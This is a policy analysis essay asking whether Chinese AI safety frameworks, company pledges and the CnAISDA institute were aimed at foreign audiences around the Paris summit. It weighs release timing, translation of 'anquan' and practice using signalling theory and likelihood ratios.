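# Are Chinese AI safety documents written for foreign audiences? The evidence from timing, language and practice

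## Which documents are at issue, and who issued them?

Since October 2023, Chinese ministries, state think tanks, laboratories and companies have published documents on AI safety, the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Several appeared around the time of an international summit, and most exist in English as well as Chinese. How much weight they deserve depends partly on their intended readers. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat texts aimed at foreigners as part of China's diplomacy and consider those aimed at Chinese officials and developers more likely to reflect real thinking and foreshadow rules.

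On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the "2024 Commitments"). Their promises included setting up safety teams, having specialists attack their models to find weaknesses before release, and informing the public about the models' limits. Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries had signed a similar pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul Commitments"), where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu AI, a start-up. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and finds the wording of the two texts similar and sometimes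 identical. Sixteen firms that had not signed in Seoul thus signed a similar pledge at home, less than seven weeks before the next summit opened in Paris.

### The summits and the safety institutes

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the companies made their pledge. France held the third, renamed the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. China sent a vice premier as Xi Jinping's special representative and signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

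An AI safety institute is a publicly backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, does technical research, contributes to standards and shares findings with its counterparts abroad. Britain and the United States launched the first two at Bletchley. Some companies agreed to let the British institute test their models before release, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. At the Seoul summit, a group of governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. China attended but did not join that group. When the network's ten founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024, China had no seat, though individual Chinese experts took part in some meetings.

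*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the guesses then circulating about this absence. Bureaucratic friction may have delayed a Chinese institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited. Outsiders do not seem to know which explanation is right. Eight Chinese institutions then launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

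### The documents

The table lists the documents in order of release. TC260 is China's national cybersecurity standards committee, and the World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual meeting in Shanghai.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal force | Languages | Place of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomatic statement | Chinese, English | Beijing, Belt and Road Forum |
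| 9 September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Non-binding guidance | Chinese, English | Guangzhou, Cybersecurity Week |
| 24 December 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments ("2024 Commitments") | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, with 17 companies | Voluntary pledge | Chinese; an English text exists | China |
| 11 February 2025 | Founding announcement of CnAISDA | Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks | None | English-only website before the launch | Paris, beside the AI Action Summit |
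| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan ("Action Plan") | Chinese government | Diplomatic statement | Chinese, English | Shanghai, WAIC |
| 26 July 2025 | China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework ("2025 Commitments Framework") | CAICT, a state think tank, with CnAISDA partners | Voluntary pledge | Chinese, English | Shanghai, WAIC |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary guidance | Chinese, English | Shanghai |
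| 15 September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Non-binding guidance | Chinese, English | Kunming, Cybersecurity Week |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Non-binding guidance | Chinese, English | Jinan, Cybersecurity Week |

None of these documents is legally binding. China's binding AI rules are mainly in the 2023 measures on generative AI, which require developers of public chatbots and image generators to register with the government. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a developer must test the model against a bank of questions and give regulators access to it before release; 302 systems had registered by the end of 2024. The tests focus on domestic concerns such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and commercial violations.

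Non-binding texts can still have consequences in China, so a document's lack of legal force does not by itself mean it was made for show. Four months after the first TC260 framework, the committee circulated a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Singer traces Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations that working groups of the industry alliance behind the 2024 Commitments made in 2019 and 2020, along with an earlier industry pledge.

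The best available date for the 2024 Commitments is 24 December, 48 days before the Paris summit opened. The exact day matters because any argument about Paris depends on counting back from the summit, but the only source for it is Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter issue on the first months of 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates its English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) to 1 December, which would make the gap 71 days. That date looks like a placeholder for the month, since AGORA also files TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) under 1 September, although TC260 released it on the 9th. A later report from CAICT, the think tank that drafted the pledge, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), gives only the month.

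### The issuing bodies

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the Action Plan is its sequel. Both set out China's position to other governments, so foreigners are clearly among the intended readers. The other documents come from bodies with different responsibilities.

TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which Sheehan and Singer describe as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The administration guided the framework's drafting, and the national computer emergency response centre, also under its authority, released version 2.0 jointly with TC260. The acknowledgements list government-linked technical organisations, universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. All three versions came out during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, the latest at its opening ceremony, as Xinhua's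 *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. Each has an official English version. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the English follows the Chinese in the same document, on pages 49 to 130.

The company pledges come under a different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under that ministry, says it drafted the 2024 Commitments and released them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. In the same month, the ministry set up its own technical committee for AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance. TC260 released its draft list of AI safety standards in January, so two branches of the state were planning such standards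 at the same time. That would have given the industry ministry a reason to gather leading companies behind its own text even without the Paris summit, although this is an inference from the dates and the ministry has not said so.

CnAISDA's official status is harder to determine. Its eight founders are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories (the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute) and two government-affiliated think tanks, one of them CAICT. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a formal government office. The association claimed government backing, but in early 2025 Concordia AI was still waiting for an official to publicly endorse the association. Two municipal bodies with similar aims, founded in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024, were not listed as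 members.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote the July 2025 risk framework, together with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and promotes international cooperation on it. Concordia AI also writes the newsletter that gives the date of the 2024 Commitments, so it both takes part in these events and reports on them.

The signatories of the 2024 Commitments, the Chinese pledge, include private groups such as Tencent and Ant, start-ups, and state-owned telecommunications companies (China Mobile and an arm of China Telecom). Two of the start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed a foreign pledge, the Seoul Commitments, on 7 February 2025, which brought the number of Chinese companies on that list to three (MLex, 2025). The other fourteen original signatories of the 2024 Commitments signed only the Chinese pledge, which had 22 signatories by January 2026.

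The motives of each Chinese issuer therefore need to be assessed separately. Analysts at the same American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, reached opposite conclusions about two of them. Sheehan and Singer judge that TC260's framework is mainly for domestic use, as a guide for the bureaucracy to future standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that government support for CnAISDA probably stems mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. Both judgements can be right, but neither can be applied to the company pledges without separate evidence.

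The bodies are also linked. CAICT helped found CnAISDA and led the release of the 2025 Commitments Framework at the association's session in Shanghai. TC260 presented its first framework as a way to implement the foreign ministry's Initiative. A standards committee might cite a diplomatic text to reach foreign readers, or simply because officials in China are expected to show that their work follows from a leader's initiative.

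### *Anquan*: safety and security in one word

The Chinese titles of TC260's framework and of both company pledges contain the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, and "security" for attackers or threats to the state. Chinese uses *anquan* for all of these, including in the terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". The word is also politically important, since Xi Jinping has made the balance between development and *anquan* one of his central themes.

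Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they have not always chosen the same word. TC260 calls its document a "Safety Governance Framework" in English, but Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's English website, used "security". The official English version of the Communist Party Central Committee's July 2024 call for AI oversight used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The English title of the 2025 Commitments Framework uses both. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, CAICT had to print the English names to make its sentence about the change intelligible, because the two names are the same in Chinese.

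The risks in version 3.0 of TC260's framework include models that invent facts, models that produce illegal content, autonomous cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. They also include foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software, which few English readers would expect to find under "safety". CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit. An English title with "safety" in it may be an attempt to match the wording of the summits, but it may equally be an ordinary translation of a word that Chinese institutions were already using.

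### Three explanations

Foreign-audience signalling means an issuer released or worded a document mainly to change what people outside China believe about Chinese AI policy or Chinese companies. Borrowing means the issuer took the content or form from a foreign framework, whatever the motive. Independent development means the issuer developed the content from Chinese law, standards, party policy or research, without following a foreign framework.

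Signalling concerns a document's purpose, while borrowing and independent development concern its origin. A document with purely Chinese content can still be a signal to foreigners, and a ministry can copy a foreign text only for use at home. A single clause can't be both borrowed and independently developed, but a pledge may contain a promise on model testing taken from Seoul and a promise on data protection taken from Chinese regulation. Resemblance between the 2024 Commitments and the Seoul Commitments is therefore evidence of where the text came from, but it doesn't show whom CAICT and the companies hoped to impress.

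## What evidence could show that a document was meant for foreigners?

People discussing Chinese AI safety documents often confuse three questions: where the content came from, whom the issuer was addressing, and whether the issuer did what the text promised. A Chinese company could copy a promise on model testing from the Seoul Commitments, publish it in English two weeks before a summit to win over foreign customers, and still test its models as promised. Another company could base its own promise on Chinese regulations, publish it only in Chinese, and ignore it.

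Writing for a foreign audience doesn't prove insincerity. Singer's article comparing the Chinese and Seoul pledges came out on 28 January 2025, thirteen days before the Paris summit, and its subheading presents the summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. Singer or the publisher very probably chose the date with the summit in mind, but that is no reason to doubt the analysis.

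### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have a theory of when to believe someone who has a reason to mislead. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell, when hiring, how productive an applicant will be. The employer can see characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age, and others that they can, such as education. Spence calls the changeable ones signals. Education helps the employer tell applicants apart only if it is easier for productive people to acquire than for less productive people.

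In Spence's numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who meets the requirement keeps 2 − *y\**, which is less than the lower wage of 1 if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant keeps 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants meet it, and the employer is right to trust it. If it is 0.5, everyone meets it and the employer learns nothing about who is more productive.

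Drafting and translating a pledge for a website costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, so foreign readers cannot use the pledge to tell them apart. A message that anyone can send at almost no cost is called cheap talk. Letting outsiders test a model before release can help readers distinguish the two, because a careless company runs a higher risk that the testers will find something that delays the launch. An act that an insincere party would find too expensive to imitate is called a costly signal.

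Political scientists usually start from Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which describes two ways for leaders to convince other states. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilising troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and Fearon found it puzzling that this logic does not hold in all real cases. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) showed that bluffing becomes possible once a model recognises that mobilisation both costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war.

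*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two types of costly signal to sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the other side does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. The sender bears reducible costs at once but recovers part of them by following through. In Quek's experiments, people found a low-cost signal no more believable than a free one when the cost was sunk, tied-hands or instalment, and only a high cost made it more credible. Even a small reducible cost made a signal more credible.

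CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI in a 2023 brief. It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. By that scheme the 2024 Commitments tie the companies' hands, but how much they constrain a company depends on who would punish it for breaking them. Fearon had a domestic public in mind. For a Chinese AI company, the domestic audience that matters most is probably the industry ministry, whose think tank drafted the pledge. If officials expect the signatories to comply, foreigners have more reason to trust the pledge than its voluntary status suggests. Publicity inside China would then make a pledge more believable abroad, and it also makes it less likely that the pledge was only for show.

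However, the burden a measure imposes is evidence of sincerity, not of its intended audience. China's registration rules for chatbots create real work for developers, and foreigners can learn from them how seriously Chinese regulators take certain risks, but the rules serve domestic purposes. Spence points out that students need not think of themselves as signalling when they get an education, and CSET likewise warns that not all signals are intentional. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal's meaning depends on how a community uses it rather than on what it literally denotes. In this broad sense, nearly any Chinese rule can be a signal to foreigners. Foreign-audience signalling is narrower because it depends on the issuer's intent, so favourable coverage in the Western press cannot establish it.

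### One text for two audiences

Most of the documents exist in Chinese and English, so their issuers address at least two groups of readers. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that the presence of one audience can either discipline or subvert what a speaker tells the other. A later paper, *Lobbying with two audiences*, defines "mutual discipline" as the case where the speaker reveals the truth in public but would not reveal it to the audiences separately. Under "mutual subversion", the speaker would reveal the truth to the audiences separately but does not reveal it in public.

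A company might want foreign governments to believe it would hold back a dangerous model, and Chinese investors to believe that nothing will hold it back. It can please both with separate texts, but if it has to publish the same text to both, it must choose, and readers learn more from its choice. The same company might, however, admit a flaw in its model to a Chinese regulator and leave the flaw out of anything that foreigners can read. Addressing both audiences together can therefore make a speaker reveal more (mutual discipline) or less (mutual subversion). *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline disappears once speakers can prove what they say, while mutual subversion remains possible. A company with test results that others can check might thus tell a regulator more in private than it would publish, so a lack of public reports does not show that nobody has seen the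 results.

Differences between language versions therefore matter most on points where Chinese and foreign readers want to hear different things. A promise to halt development that appeared only in English would be strong evidence that the text was adapted for foreigners, while the choice between "safety" and "security" in a title would be much weaker evidence. Identical versions don't show whom the issuer most wanted to reach, but they make it harder to argue that the issuer was telling foreigners something it would not say at home.

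### Adopting the form without the practice

A company can also sign a pledge and neglect it without trying to deceive anyone abroad. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) give the standard account of how this happens. They argue that organisations adopt the departments, programmes and procedures that their society regards as proper, whether or not these improve the work, because an organisation without them looks negligent. Even economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes can help to reassure an organisation's investors.

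But the accepted procedures are general and the daily work is specific, so the two conflict. Organisations often respond by keeping the formal structure and letting the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They expect such organisations to state vague goals, avoid data on results and keep inspection to a minimum. In their example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore information on cure rates. Organisations in the same industry end up with similar formal structures while doing quite different things.

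The borrowing explanation can therefore also account for broken promises. If the Chinese companies signed the 2024 Commitments because a respectable AI company is supposed to have such a pledge, we would expect wording close to the Seoul text, a safety team on the organisation chart and little information about what the team does. The companies could have wanted the respect of Chinese officials. Meyer and Rowan also insist that decoupling is not fraud, since staff may work hard to make the arrangement succeed.

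Broken promises do little to distinguish borrowing from insincere signalling, since both would produce them. Actions that foreigners don't see may be better evidence. A company that cared only about foreign opinion would have no reason to set up a safety committee that foreigners never hear about, while a company adopting the accepted form might well set one up and announce it only in Chinese.

Any test of conduct also needs to compare Chinese companies with companies elsewhere. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments had not published the safety framework they promised, and five of the eight were not Chinese. Publication is also an imperfect measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger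 internal controls than one with more. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that adding oversight bodies can weaken an organisation's control over its AI systems by scattering authority among them. If that is right, a company could keep all its published commitments without becoming safer.

Similar wording needs the same care, because organisations may come to resemble one another by facing the same technical problems, as Meyer and Rowan recognise. Two companies that sell chatbots will both want to find the weaknesses before their customers do, so both could easily promise to test their models without either copying the other. The same promises in the same order, or the same unusual phrase, would be much harder to explain without copying. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of research since Meyer and Rowan, criticises many studies for treating similarity as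 a cause of the spread of ideas, when it is only a possible result. To show borrowing, one has to trace how the wording got from one document to the other.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main one.

| Evidence | Foreign-audience signalling | Borrowing | Independent development | Where two predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
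| Timing | Shortly before or at an event that foreigners attend | Any time after the foreign text appeared | Follows Chinese laws, party decisions or standards plans | Signalling and independent development: release at a Chinese event with foreign guests |
| Language | English version at the same time or earlier, adapted to foreign readers | Chinese text that reads like a translation; English version optional | Chinese version first; any English version is a plain translation | Borrowing and independent development: no special effort on the English |
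| Domestic publicity | Little, or with a different message from the one abroad | Wide, if the issuer wants respect at home | Wide, and aimed at officials and developers | Borrowing and independent development: wide publicity at home |
| Wording | Terms that foreigners know and value | Same clauses, order and odd phrases as the foreign text | Terms found in earlier Chinese rules and research | Signalling and borrowing: resemblance to foreign texts |
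| Practice | If insincere, companies keep only the promises that foreigners can check; if sincere, they keep the rest too | Structures exist, but practice varies | Companies keep the promises that Chinese rules already require | Insincere signalling and borrowing: broken promises |

Publicity and language are the most useful evidence for distinguishing signalling from the other two explanations, because only signalling predicts more effort to reach readers abroad than at home. Evidence of copying does not count against signalling, so the useful comparison is between borrowed texts meant for foreigners and those meant for use at home.

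### How much a release date can prove

Timing is the evidence people cite most readily, and a likelihood ratio can roughly measure its strength. This ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if an explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should change nobody's mind. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely if the explanation is true.

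Multiplying the ratio by the odds before seeing the evidence gives the odds after seeing it. A 20% chance that a pledge was aimed at foreigners is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a ratio of 6 raises those odds to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a critic picks one summit before looking at any release dates and counts any document published in the 60 days before it as timed for the summit. If the issuer had no interest in the summit and was equally likely to publish on any day of the year, the chance of publishing in that window would be 60/365, or 16%. If the issuer was aiming at the summit, the chance would be at most 100%. Publication in the window is therefore at most about six times as likely (100/16) from an issuer aiming at the summit as from one with no interest in it.

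Suppose the critic would have been just as impressed by a release before any of four yearly events, such as the AI summit, the Shanghai conference, the opening of the UN General Assembly and a meeting of heads of government. If the four windows do not overlap, they cover 240 days, or 66% of the year, and the ratio falls to at most 1.5 to 1. The reader who began at 20% would move only to about 27%.

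Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) shows how easily timing can be read as evidence of motive. Anthropic, an American company, filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 and published a call for a coordinated slowdown in AI development three days later. The article treats the short gap as a sign of commercial motives. But it also mentions a large funding round a week before the filing, a White House order on AI two days before the call and a new Anthropic model five days after the call, and a critic could have built a similar story on any of them. The three-day gap would be much stronger evidence if someone had named the listing in advance as the event to watch.

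The same article describes Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and treats this too as part of the company's image. Anthropic said the dispute would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. By Spence's reasoning, a refusal that expensive is some evidence of sincerity if Anthropic expected the cost, though it can also be good publicity.

Even the 6 to 1 ratio is an upper limit, and the real figure is likely lower. An issuer aiming at foreigners might release its document outside the window because of a slow approval or a late signature, or because it prefers another occasion. If only half of such issuers release their documents in the window, the ratio is about 3 to 1. The assumption that a domestic document is equally likely to appear on any day is also doubtful. TC260 has released every version of its framework during Cybersecurity Week, and other Chinese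 bodies may hurry to finish projects before the end of the year. If 30% of purely domestic pledges came out in the same 60 days, the ratio would be at most about 3.3 to 1, even if every issuer aiming at foreigners released its document in the window. We could estimate the actual percentage from the release dates of the same bodies' earlier documents that had no foreign audience.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how many documents the critic looked at. With nine unrelated documents, each with a 16% chance of falling in the window, the chance that at least one does so by accident is about 80%, so it would be misleading to pick out that one afterwards and quote 6 to 1. Two hits can be much stronger evidence than one, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, here giving 36 to 1. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the releases were independent.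 CAICT drafted the 2024 Commitments and also helped to found CnAISDA, so a single decision within CAICT could explain the timing of both.

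## Were the company pledges and the new safety institute timed for Paris?

The 2024 Commitments came out 48 days before the Paris summit, and CnAISDA's founders launched it on the summit's second day, 11 February 2025. The two have different histories, so CAICT's part in both doesn't make them one campaign. There is a much stronger case that CnAISDA was aimed at a foreign audience than that the Commitments were.

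### From Seoul to San Francisco

The organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies because, according to Singer, they realised that an international pledge needed companies from the country with the second most advanced models. Only Zhipu AI signed. Singer does not take this as proof that the other Chinese companies were uninterested, but does not explain why they did not sign. The British government used the one Chinese signature in its press release on the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments*, which listed China among the home countries of companies that had promised to withhold models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

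China was also absent when the network of AI safety institutes met in San Francisco that November. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. DigiChina thinks China was absent at least partly because it had no such institute, so the network had no obvious Chinese body to admit.

Some people in Beijing saw the network as a closed club. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a Tsinghua University think tank led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. CISS's Chinese-language preview of the meeting, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), predicted that the meeting would deepen the division of AI governance into rival camps and that Western testing standards would become a technical barrier for everyone else. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris,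 attributes a similar view to the Chinese delegation there.

In the preview, CISS researchers also criticized summits in general, saying they expected governments to respond with symbolic declarations and new policies that attract international attention but change little in practice. They did not single out China. Still, Fu Ying's own think tank understood how a summit can encourage documents written for show less than three months before she presented CnAISDA in Paris.

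A government that cared about its standing abroad therefore had reason to want both an institute and more company pledges before Paris, but that may not be why the two appeared when they did.

### The December pledge

Some evidence does connect the pledge with foreigners. In the English text, the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) and the signatories call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community". The alliance was also working with the British and Singaporean safety institutes on risk management and on recognising each other's benchmarks, according to *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

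CAICT's vice president, Wei Liang, then cited the pledge in Paris, at the launch of CnAISDA, as a sign that Chinese industry was taking the initiative on safety, according to the organisers' account in the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). But his list of Chinese achievements also included the national AI plan of 2017, which was written years before the summit, so his citing the pledge there does not show that it was released for the summit.

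The bodies concerned are also busy at the end of the year. CAICT published three other reports in December 2024, on AI development, governance and risk, according to Concordia AI's review of the year. On 27 December, three days after the pledge, the industry ministry held the first meeting of its new AI standards committee, as reported in Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*. A pledge from the ministry's think tank is consistent with this year-end activity, so its closeness to Paris is weaker evidence that it was timed for the event.

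A regular meeting of the alliance would be an even simpler explanation for the date. AIIA uses its plenary meetings to release this kind of document. At the sixteenth, held in Beijing on 3 February 2026, it announced a joint initiative on "green" AI and a new version of its safety benchmark, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). But the plenaries have no fixed date, and the seventeenth followed only 65 days later, on 9 April, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). The alliance has averaged about two plenaries a year since its founding in 2017, so one in late December 2024 is possible, but neither Concordia AI nor Singer mentions a plenary in connection with the pledge. If the alliance did meet on 24 December, the 48-day gap before Paris would be very weak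 evidence that the pledge was timed for the summit.

AIIA's known plans give little support to the idea of a campaign for Paris. SESEC described the alliance's work on 26 November 2024, four weeks before the pledge. One of AIIA's three main lines of work already included guiding the industry towards self-discipline. The international events it planned to support in 2025 included a UN-sponsored AI summit in Geneva and a BRICS forum in Xiamen, but not the Paris summit. However, the pledge does not appear in these plans either, so SESEC's list may have been incomplete.

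CAICT's follow-up is more informative. According to Concordia AI, it asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. The deadline fell 32 days after the Paris summit closed. If CAICT had mainly wanted to impress the summit, it should have collected this material in January, so that Wei Liang could present examples along with the pledge. The date fits a domestic programme that started at the turn of the year and gave companies a little under three months to reply.

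### Why not sign the Seoul text?

The best-known objection to the signalling explanation is that the companies could have signed a foreign pledge but signed a Chinese one instead. The Seoul list was still open. MiniMax and 01.AI joined it in February 2025, and any of the others that wanted recognition abroad could presumably have applied too. Foreign governments and journalists already knew the Seoul list but needed the Chinese pledge explained to them.

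This objection is weaker than it looks because the two texts contain different commitments. Companies that sign the Seoul Commitments promise to publish a safety framework and to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases. The Chinese pledge requires companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines" but includes no comparable promise to halt development or deployment. A company that wanted some credit abroad while promising little could therefore reasonably prefer the Chinese text. The companies may also have had political reasons to avoid a list kept by the British government, although none has said so.

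The two late signatures are also hard to interpret because the hosts did not publicise them. MLex noticed them on 7 February, three days before the summit, when the British government updated its list. The British technology ministry did not respond to a request for comment. Geopolitechs blames the summit's organisers for the silence, saying the website was updated without any announcement. Two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, joined just as quietly. The lack of publicity thus reflects a choice by the hosts, who had advertised a Chinese signature in May 2024 but did not do so in 2025, and tells us little about whether MiniMax and 01.AI wanted attention.

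If anything, these two signatures look more aimed at Paris than the December pledge does. The two companies joined a foreign list just before the meeting where signatories were expected to present their safety frameworks. But they were only two of the sixteen companies that had signed the Chinese pledge and not the Seoul one.

### A home-grown text first?

This order of events would fit Singer's view that China often launches a domestic project, phrased in the party's own vocabulary, before it moves closer to an international effort. Singer argues that an idea is more likely to last in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. Singer cites the precedent of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023.

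If Singer is right, a document can be timed for a summit and still be written for Chinese readers. The summit sets the deadline, and having a text written in China makes it easier for Chinese officials and companies to accept what comes next. A release shortly before Paris would then suggest that CAICT had the summit in mind, but not that it wanted to impress foreign attendees.

Singer gives only one precedent for the pattern, and it is an imperfect one. The foreign ministry released the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, which had its own date and foreign guests, so Bletchley need not have determined the timing. The Initiative was also a diplomatic text from the start, unlike a company pledge. China kept using it after Bletchley, submitting it again to a UN commission on science and technology two years later (China, 2025).

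The pledge itself is a second, fairer case, because Singer wrote before the outcome was known. On 28 January 2025, Singer suggested that the pledge could foreshadow more Chinese signatures on the Seoul list. Ten days later, two more Chinese companies had signed. The other fourteen companies did not follow, so the prediction was right that more would sign but too optimistic about how many.

Other cases happened in the opposite order. Zhipu AI signed in Seoul seven months before the Chinese pledge existed. At the United Nations, China co-sponsored an American resolution on trustworthy AI in March 2024, then introduced its own in July, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Singer could reply that both resolutions already had Chinese roots in the 2023 Initiative. But the Initiative is so general that it could count as the forerunner of almost anything, which would make the pattern very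 hard to disprove.

Chinese bodies also publish on AI safety when no AI summit is near. In September 2024, five months before Paris, TC260 released its first framework and CAICT published a report on the safety of large models. AIIA launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of test questions for models, in April 2024, only weeks before the Seoul summit. But the questions dealt mostly with Chinese content rules, so they seem unlikely to have been meant for the summit. A critic could still link the September documents to the UN's Summit of the Future, a large international meeting held that month, where China's foreign minister announced a plan for AI capacity-building.

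The timing of the 2024 Commitments is therefore only weak evidence of a foreign audience. CAICT must have known that foreigners would read the pledge, and it was evidently glad to cite it in Paris. But AIIA's existing work on self-discipline, the year-end calendar and the March deadline can explain the release without the summit. The pledge may well have been meant for both domestic and foreign readers, and we cannot determine from its date which mattered more.

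### CnAISDA and its launch in Paris

The evidence on CnAISDA is much less ambiguous, although the idea predates the final preparations for the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest history, based on dozens of interviews. It dates the first public sign to a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, where comments by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, led several Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. The Communist Party's call for AI safety oversight followed in July. Over the next months, rumours spread, several groups seemed to compete for the role, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared.

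In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke at the United Nations and showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. DigiChina found that an anonymous website with the same Chinese name was online that month. The network was therefore not invented at short notice for Paris, but its early history does not point to a purely domestic project either. Singer and colleagues think that the founding of the British and American institutes, and the chance to work with them, prompted the experts involved to act, and Zeng showed his slide to an international audience.

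The founders then made no official announcement that autumn. Competition between the candidates may explain the delay, since a network of eight institutions spared the government from choosing one. But it does not explain why the founders announced the network at a side event in Paris. A body meant mainly for Chinese developers could have started work at any time and been announced at any of several conferences in China.

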